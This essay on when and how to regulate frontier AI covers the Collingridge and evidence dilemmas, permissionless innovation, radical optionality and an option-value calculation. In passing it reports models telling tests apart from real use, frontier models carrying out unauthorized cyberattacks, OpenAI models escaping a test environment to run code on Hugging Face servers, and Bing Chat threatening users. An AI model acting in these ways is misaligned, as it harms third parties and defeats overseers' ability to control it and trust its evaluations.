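# Designing AI policy for present dangers while preparing to respond faster to new ones

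## Why the timing of AI rules is hard

Governments regulate AI to try to limit its harms while people go on using it. Much of the dispute over regulation is about timing, because a legislature that writes a rule early may target the wrong risk, and waiting may mean the rule comes after the harm. The dispute centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, which can write software, answer expert questions in science and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

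By early December 2026 the law on these models was patchy. The European Union had its AI Act, and California, New York and Illinois had passed transparency laws for frontier developers. At the US federal level, the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expected the incoming Congress to press for frontier safety rules but thought divided government left their scope and timing uncertain.

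### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

The problem is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and people now call it the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to control in its early years, but nobody yet knows enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. Once the effects are plain, control has become costly and slow. This summary is close to his own wording, which *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) reproduces. His best-known sentence, which a contributor to Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) picked out, begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

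Early rules are hard partly because they are difficult to justify. An official may suspect the right danger and still lack the grounds to burden everyone who stands to benefit from the technology. Later, the difficulty is mostly resistance from firms that have invested in the technology and customers who have changed their habits, since both will fight to keep what they have. By then, the technology is often "so much part of the whole economics and social fabric" that controlling it is extremely hard, according to a line from Collingridge quoted by the technology-policy blog Technology Liberation Front (2018).

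Regulation of past technologies has gone better than the dilemma alone would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, distinguishes between knowing what a risk is and how it arises, and being able to do something about it. Strength in one has sometimes made up for weakness in the other. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they began to clean them up, but they caught up because the pollutants were measurable and well understood. Nobody could calculate the odds of a rare reactor failure with much confidence, but technically competent operators ran the plants and added layers of safeguards. The article puts AI among the harder cases because it is a "weakly defined" technology. The name covers many different activities, so a rule can easily cover too much or too little. The article also counts catching up as a success only where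 the harm involves no sudden collapse and nothing irreversible, which is a large assumption to make about AI.

Collingridge advised dealing with the dilemma by preferring decisions that can be corrected, avoiding dependence on any single technology and keeping future options open. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value". Genus and Stirling complain, with some justification, that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies.

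The pacing problem is that law changes more slowly than technology. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, ties it to the Collingridge dilemma. The two often appear together, but they are separate problems. A legislature that could pass any statute overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still face the Collingridge dilemma because it would not know what to write.

AI advances much faster than governments pass laws. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* notes that the EU's AI Act took over three years to pass. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own has doubled every seven months on average since 2019. At that rate, task length doubles about five times in three years, so it would grow roughly thirtyfold between the first draft of a law and its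 adoption. Still, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, grants in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments have grave powers and that it is usually best if they do not use them hastily.

Passing the AI Act faster would not have been enough to fix it, because a law can lag behind current technology and still be written before there is enough evidence. Centre for Future Generations argues that the Act was slow but may also be premature, because it could lock European institutions onto a path that does not match how AI develops. The Act largely leaves out defence, labour disruption and the concentration of power, and it will be difficult to amend.

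### The evidence dilemma

In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Policymakers may entrench ineffective or harmful measures if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The report has more than 100 expert contributors and guidance from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, and it makes no policy recommendations.

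The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), attributed the dilemma to the pace and unpredictability of AI progress, which would often force policymakers to weigh benefits and risks without much scientific evidence. The newer wording puts more emphasis on how slowly evidence arrives. This shift is useful because governments can address the delay by paying for tests and requiring disclosure.

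More funding won't remove some of the delay, though. Researchers who want to know whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon cannot lawfully run that experiment, so they often measure how much it helps with harmless procedures instead. Bengio and colleagues found that earlier studies of this kind had small samples and went out of date as the models improved. Models can also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so passing a test before release is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Developers, who know most about their own systems, have commercial reasons to keep that knowledge private.

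There is also evidence from inside the industry that acting early has drawbacks. Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly run into them with its own voluntary safety framework. He thinks that with a fixed list of requirements for future models, items that turn out to matter very little may well take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks never appear on the list. The figure is an illustration rather than a measurement, and Amodei runs a company that binding rules would constrain. But Anthropic had the advantages of writing these rules for itself and being able to change them at will, which a legislature lacks.

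### A duty, a trigger, a power and an agency

People debating AI policy tend to use the word "regulation" for four different things. A duty in force binds developers today, whether or not anything has gone wrong. A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that activates a heavier duty or a public power. A legal power held in reserve lets an official issue an order, such as a halt, but changes nothing until the official uses it. The fourth is an agency with the staff, information, test facilities and money to use that power. A government can have any one of these without the others, and Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, call for triggers, powers and capable institutions as separate needs.

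Take a model that gives real help with cyberattacks. It finds flaws in widely used software and writes the code that exploits them.

If a transparency duty is already in force, the developer must disclose how it tests for such abilities, publish its safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei describes the aims of the state transparency laws in roughly these terms. The duty lets outsiders see the danger, but it does not keep the model off the market.

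Suppose the law also requires developers to restrict a model to vetted security teams if the model can break into a simulated company network without human help. Specialists call such a rule an if-then commitment when a company adopts it for itself. The rule depends on accurate measurement, but cyber tests err in both directions, as Bengio and colleagues explain in the 2026 report. A model trained on the test problems will score too high, while outside testers have sometimes added software tools around a model and found more hacking ability than pre-release tests did.

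If the developer disputes the result and announces a release date, somebody has to be able to forbid the release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation regime, and would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model came out. In December 2026 all three were bills or drafts. The power to enforce a law can also begin well after the law is adopted. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary by the research institute BISI, gave 2 August 2026 as the start of the European Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act, which the EU had adopted well before then.

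The last and least visible requirement is control capacity. An official with the power to stop the release needs colleagues who can read the test results, access to the model to repeat the tests, and enough confidence in both to sign an order that will cost a company a lot of money. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts the ability to build political support as part of this capacity, alongside technical skill, administration and legal authority. The decision is also harder than a yes or no, because a broad ban would slow down defenders, who use the same abilities to find and repair flaws. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which let anyone with suitable hardware run the model), the order has to come before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

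These four things also differ in who pays for them and when. From the first day, a duty costs developers money and an agency costs taxpayers money. A trigger costs little until a model meets it, if someone is already testing. Plenty of people oppose new duties but favour a large new agency, and those positions are consistent because the costs fall on different groups.

### Present and prospective dangers

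Timing AI rules is a different problem for present dangers than for prospective ones. In this debate, a danger is present if there are documented cases of it, and prospective if the evidence for it consists of laboratory results, models and argument.

AI misuse in cyberattacks is a present danger. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers are using general-purpose AI in their operations. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, points in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* to attacks in late 2025 that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and were allegedly carried out by a Chinese state-sponsored group. Most of the evidence, however, comes from incident reports and threat intelligence, which rarely show how much the AI contributed.

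AI agents that go beyond what their operators permitted now belong in the same category, even when no criminal is involved. AP reported in December 2026 that frontier models had carried out unauthorized cyberattacks.

AI help with novel biological weapons is still a future risk, but the evidence is worrying. One study in the 2026 report found that an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. It is unclear whether such help would be enough to produce a working weapon. An attacker would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures, and experts disagree about how effective those barriers are.

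Loss of human control is the most disputed of the four. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They judged that current systems lacked the abilities for it, and found that some experts consider it implausible while others take even human extinction seriously. Their evidence, however, stops before December 2025.

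Some AI dangers have quickly gone from prospective to present. In 2024 Bengio, Hinton and colleagues listed hacking among the fields in which AI was making progress and might soon pose new problems of control. According to the February 2026 safety report, evidence of real-world attacks with AI had emerged since its previous edition, thirteen months earlier. By the end of 2026 the attacks included some that no human had authorized. Such unauthorized attacks are still far from loss of control as the report defines it, since operators can usually shut the agent down, but they are real cases that bear on the question of control. In June 2026 Amodei described the cyber risk as present, expected that biological risks might soon follow, and thought serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind. This is a forecast by an interested party, and others would order the risks differently.

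Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argue that governments need not choose between present and emerging risks, because the two often share mechanisms and solutions. This seems right for testing and incident reporting, but less convincing for measures that address only one danger. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, does nothing about cyberattacks and competes for the same officials and legislative time.

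### Four positions

Some people want governments to wait until AI has caused harm before imposing new duties, and then to respond with existing or narrowly written law. Others want governments to build capacity before imposing rules. Winter and Bullock's "radical optionality", for example, is a strategy of avoiding heavy rules now while spending heavily on the ability to regulate later. A third group would bind developers now and include ways to tighten the rules later. Amodei recommends this approach, proposing mandatory testing and a government power to block a release. The most restrictive position would bar developers from building or releasing the most powerful systems until they have shown that those systems are safe.

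## The case for acting only on demonstrated harm

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has long argued for what he calls "permissionless innovation". R Street's *The high price of regulating AI* summarizes his view that people should be free to experiment with a technology unless it poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses. He opposes a precautionary default, which would place broad duties on developers before anyone has shown a problem.

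Thierer's "unless" lets a government act before anyone is harmed if the threat is concrete and close. Some people who share his outlook drop this exception. Mani Basharzad of the Institute of Economic Affairs in London writes, "We should do nothing about AI," in Townhall's *AI Regulation Has a Fundamental Problem* (2026). He wants policymakers to respond to the effects AI is having and ignore the ones it might have.

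### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, oppose heavy restrictions for a different reason. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. AI methods can improve quickly, they argue, but most of the effects come later, once companies have built products and organisations have changed how they work. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned the layout. The essay cites a study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

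If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments will usually have time to see a problem and respond. They therefore recommend that governments work to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, which means taking steps now to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They reject nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers or a ban on publishing model weights. But they support some regulation whatever the future of AI, including transparency requirements for developers, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. These measures would bind companies before any catastrophe. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not extend to laws on harms that generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

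The argument is weakest where it infers that AI's future effects will be slow because its effects so far have been. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls this a non sequitur, since the effects may be gradual only at first. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock give examples of experts who misjudged exponential growth, including the International Energy Agency, which repeatedly predicted that solar power would level off or shrink while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year.

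Slow adoption also offers little protection against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan accept in a follow-up essay of May 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that an attacker does not have to wait for a large organisation to change its habits. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, their case rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how well society prepares. These claims are separate from the argument about slow adoption, and the history of electrification does not support them.

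The Trump administration has publicly preferred voluntary measures. Its June 2026 executive order disclaimed any authority for mandatory licensing, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) noted, and its September accord with AI companies was voluntary. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the companies could regulate themselves and that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium.

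### The argument in steps

The argument is that regulators know too little to act well before harm appears. An insurer can price car accidents from records of past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules of the game. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI catastrophe has neither a record nor a precise model, so estimates of its probability are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. They think a state should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Regulators who know too little also draw bad categories. A law that labels all of insurance "high-risk" may treat software that reads scanned forms like software that decides claims.

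This is a good argument against precise-looking probabilities of doom but a weaker one for waiting, because Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that the consequences of inaction are massively uncertain.

Early rules also tend to favour large companies, because they can spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork over billions in revenue. Licensing would concentrate the market further, and if many products run on one company's model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Thierer has complained that informal national-security reviews can hold up a release with little public explanation. In a column reposted in Instapundit's *America’s AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles*, the economic-policy writer James Pethokoukis calls that dicey for a wealthy company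 and impossible for a start-up that publishes its models.

The point about incumbents is a strong objection to licences and secret reviews but a much weaker one to a disclosure law that exempts small developers. Legislators can write such an exemption by setting a threshold of training compute or cost.

Supporters also insist that forgone benefits are real losses, even though nobody can identify who would have gained. Thierer and Nicholas Thielman, in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), cite a projected $10.3 trillion of AI investment between 2025 and 2032 as a sign of what a pause would put at risk. The policy analyst Dean Ball (quoted in Willison, 2026) explains that developers fear even short delays because they recover a significant fraction of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before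 competitors catch up and margins shrink.

But investment is a cost until it produces something, and a developer's lost revenue is not the same as a loss to the public. This argument is also in some tension with the "normal technology" view. If the benefits of AI take decades to spread through the economy, society should lose very little when a model is held back for a few weeks of testing, though it could lose much more from a pause of several years. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think regulation can speed adoption, as it did when the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for small drones in 2016.

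The last step in the argument is that existing law already covers much of the harm. Fraud committed with a chatbot is still illegal, and the Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices that contain AI. Sector regulators can also learn from events. After the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden stock-market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators approved new curbs on trading, including circuit breakers.

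The coverage has gaps, though. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that liability works poorly when the cause of harm is unclear, and that it may deter useful development. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that during an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's models used previously unknown software flaws to escape their test environment and run code on the production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This case is harder still because criminal hacking laws generally require a person who meant to break in, and here there may not have been one.

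Relying on old statutes can also give officials more discretion than a new statute would. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) describe how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. They call the reliance on laws written for other purposes "regulatory debt". The department needed no new AI law to do this, which should especially trouble people who distrust government power.

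### The nuclear power example

People who make this case often cite nuclear power. They say frightened regulators made reactors so expensive that American utilities stopped building them and burned coal instead, and that the smoke killed far more people than reactors had. Much of this is right. Coal is far deadlier than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, and American rules added to construction costs, sometimes by forcing changes to plants that were half built.

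The nuclear example is less useful as an argument for waiting. American reactor orders collapsed in the mid-1970s, when growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive, and economists still dispute how much of the rise in costs came from regulation. Some of the most damaging decisions also came after accidents. The US regulator tightened its rules after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which released little radiation. Germany hurried to close its reactors after the Fukushima disaster in 2011 and burned more coal than it would have otherwise. Both governments acted on a demonstrated event and arguably overreacted. Instapundit reposted Pethokoukis's column and added that rules written in a panic are even worse than other rules, which is a reason to write some of them beforehand.

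The good safety record of Western reactors is also hard to separate from the rules and layers of safeguards already described. So nuclear power is good evidence that overregulation can cause deaths, but it does little to support the view that governments should wait for harm before regulating.

Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AI with nuclear weapons. Controls on nuclear weapons were somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, whose core techniques are widely known.

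### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Calls for "evidence-based AI policy" multiplied in 2024 during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence and science. That year, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments should meet a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal" policy. They proposed cataloguing risks and possible measures, researching how much AI adds to each risk, and drawing up a blueprint to match measures to conditions in society.

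Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that requiring strong evidence before acting can delay that evidence. As an example of a developer keeping evidence to itself, they cite Microsoft, which fixed Bing Chat after it threatened users in 2023 but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and a run of successes can mislead them, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before the launch that destroyed it.

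Their reply centres on the distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems (as a ban on an ingredient does for food makers), and process regulation, which governs how they go about it (as a nutrition label requirement does). Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such process measures. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine fully in place and the US federal government had one, an institute to study AI.

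Casper and colleagues also accuse five of Bommasani's co-authors of failing to disclose ties to AI companies, and compare calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. Readers should know about the ties, but the ties do not make the argument wrong. Casper and colleagues are also too quick to dismiss the burden of process rules. They call the burden of mistakenly registering a few extra companies "practically negligible", which is believable for registration alone. But nine of the 15 measures require developers to document something, and imposing all nine could well reproduce the problem Amodei described at Anthropic, where compliance work drifts toward things that matter little.

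A larger group led by Bommasani set out a fuller position in July 2025, close to the one Casper and colleagues had defended. It wanted policy to generate evidence as well as follow it. The group said governments should give developers incentives to test models before release, require large companies to publish more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release, and protect outside researchers from bans and lawsuits. It also acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited scientific uncertainty.

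The two sides still differ over what counts as evidence. Bommasani and his co-authors say it should be credible, be useful in practice and measure marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds to what people could already do with tools like a search engine. By that standard, the evidence is solid for scams and sexual imagery made without consent, and partial for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Casper and colleagues give more weight to predictions and to warning signs inside companies. They cite the ozone layer, where scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, which led people to look for it.

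Both sides favour disclosure, outside testing and incident reporting. They still disagree about how much proof a government needs before it stops a developer from doing something, and about who decides when the proof is sufficient. During the SB 1047 debate, Transformer suggested a fair test of sincerity: anyone who asks for evidence first should name the evidence that would change their mind. The blueprint that Bommasani's group proposed in 2024 would meet this test, but Basharzad's advice to do nothing does not.

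### Responses to the events of 2026

After Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, in April 2026, the administration's preference for voluntary measures began to look less firm. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* describes a move from free deployment towards "an ad hoc licensing regime". CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes only a brief interest in licensing before the administration returned to its light-touch approach. Both descriptions fit, because the written rules stayed light while informal pressure on developers grew. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the supposedly voluntary testing programme a de facto involuntary licensing regime, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress reached much the same conclusion.

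Many supporters of permissionless innovation opposed this drift in the spring and summer. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argued that mandatory vetting would do little for security and a lot of damage to competition. Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*, argued that Mythos had changed the political debate but not the right policy. CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* praised the June order for rejecting formal licensing, but raised concerns about officials choosing which models count as "frontier" and which companies as trusted partners.

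The Hugging Face breach did not change their minds either. In September, R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (2026) compared fears about AI to the Mayan calendar's supposed prediction that the world would end in 2012. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blamed the fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and more concentrated. Thierer and Thielman attacked a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. Opposing that bill is consistent with supporting a narrower one. The Mayan comparison is a much weaker argument, because failed prophecies have no bearing on a breach that took place.

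Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* offers a more careful defence, from two writers who have spent much of their careers arguing against environmental alarm. They see little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition. They also accept that non-autonomous software can do terrible damage, and that both governments and developers must account for the risk. In their experience, new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and the remedies are more readily available and less sweeping.

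Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, two prominent economists with free-market views, joined Joseph Stiglitz and Paul Krugman in signing "We Must Act Now", an open letter calling for faster action, Townhall reported. Basharzad answered by quoting the Stanford economist John Cochrane, who said AI is visible everywhere "except in productivity and labor statistics". That is a reasonable reply to predictions of mass unemployment, but it does not address hacking, which has already caused harm. Hacking is now a concrete and near threat even by Thierer's own test, and his side has yet to agree on a targeted law to address it.

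Two months before the breach, Kapoor and Narayanan had already conceded more than most. They set a high bar for any measure that is precautionary, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. But they allowed that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. Because openly published models are only months behind the best closed ones, they would use those months to strengthen hospitals, schools and power grids. This would require Congress to fund the work and federal agencies to cooperate, and they admit that the US government is not good at either.

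## The case for building government capacity before imposing rules

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI want governments to repair this kind of weakness before they write heavy rules. Their strategy, called radical optionality, starts with staff, information and testing. Their colleague Mackenzie Arnold presented an early version at Harvard in April 2025. He offered it as an alternative to two common responses to uncertainty: doing nothing because we know too little, and regulating today because we know enough.

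In an April 2026 essay, Winter and Bullock make four assumptions. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, might arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks it will bring or how best to govern it. A technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight. And institutions that can provide that oversight take years to build, so a government that waits for transformative AI to arrive will start too late.

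The argument depends most on the fourth assumption, because a government that could set up a good agency in a month would have no reason to pay for one until it needed it. The first assumption is less demanding than it sounds. When Bullock (2026) restated the argument in July for the newsletter AI Frontiers, he addressed it to anyone who sees even a small chance of such systems arriving. An earlier draft by Winter and Bullock also assumed that the benefits of transformative AI would probably outweigh its risks. They later dropped this assumption, so people who expect the technology to do more harm than good can also accept the argument.

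### Objections to the other approaches

Winter and Bullock have some sympathy with people who would leave AI to the market, and accept that overregulation held back nuclear power. But they think the market view tacitly depends on doubting that AI will become very powerful. Someone who regrets the rules on reactors would still not let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, and transformative AI could be as important militarily as nuclear fission. If oversight is coming anyway, companies should want competent officials to do it, because an unprepared government may regulate harshly and still fail to protect anyone. Dean Ball, who drafted much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has a similar fear. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, written after Anthropic announced Mythos, he said he had long worried that policymakers would panic once a catastrophic risk appeared in a "sufficiently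 photogenic way".

The strictest form of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until someone proves it harmless. Winter and Bullock reject it because it ignores the harm that regulation can do. They take more seriously the argument that even a tiny chance of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit. They answer that the benefits may be just as large, since advanced AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They add that restrictions in democracies might not reduce the overall risk if authoritarian states continue developing AI.

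These answers are not very strong. A pause would only postpone the benefits, unless the war or pandemic came during the pause. Winter and Bullock admit that nobody can settle the balance scientifically, so they rely on the observation that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run. That is a rough guide to a technology they think may be unlike almost any other.

Winter and Bullock object to anticipatory governance, in which regulators forecast a technology's path and write rules to match, on the grounds that governments forecast badly. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and personal computers soon made most of it obsolete. The hands-off American approach to the early internet has held up better. Bad rules are also hard to remove once people have organised around them. *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, a podcast conversation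 (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026), also discusses the danger that Europe regulates without the expertise to enforce its rules. But two American examples are limited evidence, and Winter and Bullock acknowledge that they too are forecasting when they predict that AI will have military uses.

They also argue that readers who still prefer tougher rules, even those who support a treaty against frontier development, should back capacity-building in the meantime, because such a treaty has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. This is sensible except when the campaigns for the treaty and for capacity-building compete for the same legislators' attention, which they sometimes will.

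### What governments would do

The essay recommends eight kinds of measure, starting with ways to gather information. Winter and Bullock distinguish transparency requirements, which make companies publish information, from reporting requirements, which make them give it to a government agency in confidence. Publication lets academics and campaigners check the material for free, while confidential reports can include trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. Winter and Bullock want both, with the reports going to the federal government because most states could not handle them securely. Independent or government auditors would then check the companies' statements.

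They would also protect whistleblowers who report a serious danger when no law has been broken. They point out that a developer that released a model with Mythos's hacking abilities without warning would probably not have acted illegally, and that California's general whistleblower law protects only people who report violations. The state's newer AI law covers reports of catastrophic risk, but only from employees whose job is to manage it. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect anyone who told the right agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety.

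Several measures would help governments and companies learn from each other. Agencies would set up secure channels to share information with one another and with allies, and antitrust guidance would reassure companies that they may exchange safety information. Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests frontier models, a statutory basis and more money. Governments would also subsidise independent testers such as METR and Apollo Research.

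Winter and Bullock include securing model weights among their measures because a government can no longer regulate a model once a foreign power has stolen it. They propose detailed voluntary security standards, which the government could make a condition of federal contracts. They want agencies to hire more experts than current rules require, and perhaps to keep a "reserve corps" of private-sector specialists for emergencies. Their other two measures are legal definitions that an agency can update and a delay in federal preemption of state AI laws.

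### Why they would spend heavily but withhold emergency powers

Most of this agenda is moderate, but Winter and Bullock call it radical because of how much they would spend on it. In one version of the essay, they ask for "almost unlimited" spending of money, effort and political capital. Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, quotes a softer request for "an extraordinary amount" in *Import AI 456*.

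They argue that the stakes far exceed any realistic budget, so even if a measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, the remaining 5% would justify its cost a thousand times over. For a $1 billion programme, this would require a benefit of $20 trillion whenever the programme worked. A programme that prevents a global catastrophe could conceivably be worth that much, but most of the measures would only slightly improve a government's chances of preventing one. The calculation would also justify nearly every programme, so it doesn't help an official decide which to fund first. In practice, the scarce resources are experts and political attention, which governments cannot simply create.

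Winter and Bullock deliberately left out any large expansion of emergency powers like those in the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. They fear that a government could use such powers to entrench itself or punish its enemies. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of the company's models. The department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation officials usually reserve for companies like Huawei, as Mounk pointed out in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*.

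The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because an argument from enormous stakes can support nearly any budget without supporting every government power. A government that overspends on testing wastes money at worst, but one that misuses an emergency power could do as much damage as the danger the power was meant to prevent.

But a government that built capacity first, following Winter and Bullock's list, could discover that a model was dangerous and still have no clear legal means of stopping its release. Winter and Bullock want agencies to have "appropriately flexible authorities" and to respond decisively to an intolerable risk, yet the powers they list are mainly for gathering information. They also accept that in a genuine emergency one might want the executive to act quickly and without friction.

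### Option value

The theory behind the strategy comes from economists who studied irreversible decisions. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wild area before anyone knows how much people will come to value it. An owner who waits can still build later, but building destroys the wilderness for good. They showed that the expected benefits of building should therefore exceed the expected costs by some margin, even for an owner who doesn't mind risk. The margin reflects the value of being able to act on what the owner learns later.

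Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showing that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible course too often. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that could build a factory holds something like a financial option, which it gives up when it builds, so it should often wait even when the factory looks profitable on average.

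Winter and Bullock reason much as these economists do, though without citing them. In their account, a heavy rule is like the factory because a legislature will find it hard to undo. Setting up an agency is like buying an option, because a government without an agency cannot regulate well later even if it wants to.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. In the first period, a government decides whether to spend k on an agency that can test models and respond to what it finds. In the second period, everyone learns whether a serious danger is real. The agency reduces the loss by D if it is, and otherwise the government has wasted k.

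An agency costs k and would prevent losses of D if the danger is real, which has probability p. The average gain from having the agency is pD − k, so the spending pays when p is greater than k/D. If k is $1 billion and D is $200 billion, the threshold is 0.5%. At a probability of 5%, the government would gain $9 billion on average. The agency does not have to prevent the whole disaster, since cutting a $1 trillion loss by a fifth would save $200 billion.

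The case does not depend on transformative AI either. Suppose the danger is a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks, and the agency would reduce the damage by only $20 billion. The threshold rises to 5%, but attackers already use AI, so the probability of a serious wave could well be higher. This version of the argument is stronger than Winter and Bullock's because someone who thinks transformative AI is a fantasy could still accept it.

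The calculation also makes precise forecasts less important, because estimates of the danger as far apart as 2% and 40% are both above 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that such estimates are personal judgments therefore has less force here than it does against a ban. However, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* argues that people sometimes cannot assign probabilities to outcomes they can imagine, and that AI may be such a case. One response is to guard against the worst outcome, but the article warns against this where it would be very costly, sacrifice large benefits or create uncertain risks of its own. A $1 billion testing office is unlikely to do any of these things, whereas a ban on frontier development might do all three.

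Now suppose the government is also considering a binding rule. There is a 30% chance that the danger is real, in which case the rule would prevent a $200 billion loss. Either way, the rule would cost society $40 billion in benefits that nobody could recover once it passed. The government needs an agency whether it acts now or later, so the agency's cost doesn't affect the comparison.

| Choice | Result if the danger is real (30%) | Result if it is not (70%) | Average gain |
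|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the rule now | $160 billion | −$40 billion | $20 billion |
| Wait, and pass it only if the danger is real | $160 billion | $0 | $48 billion |
| Wait, but suffer $100 billion of permanent harm first | $60 billion | $0 | $18 billion |

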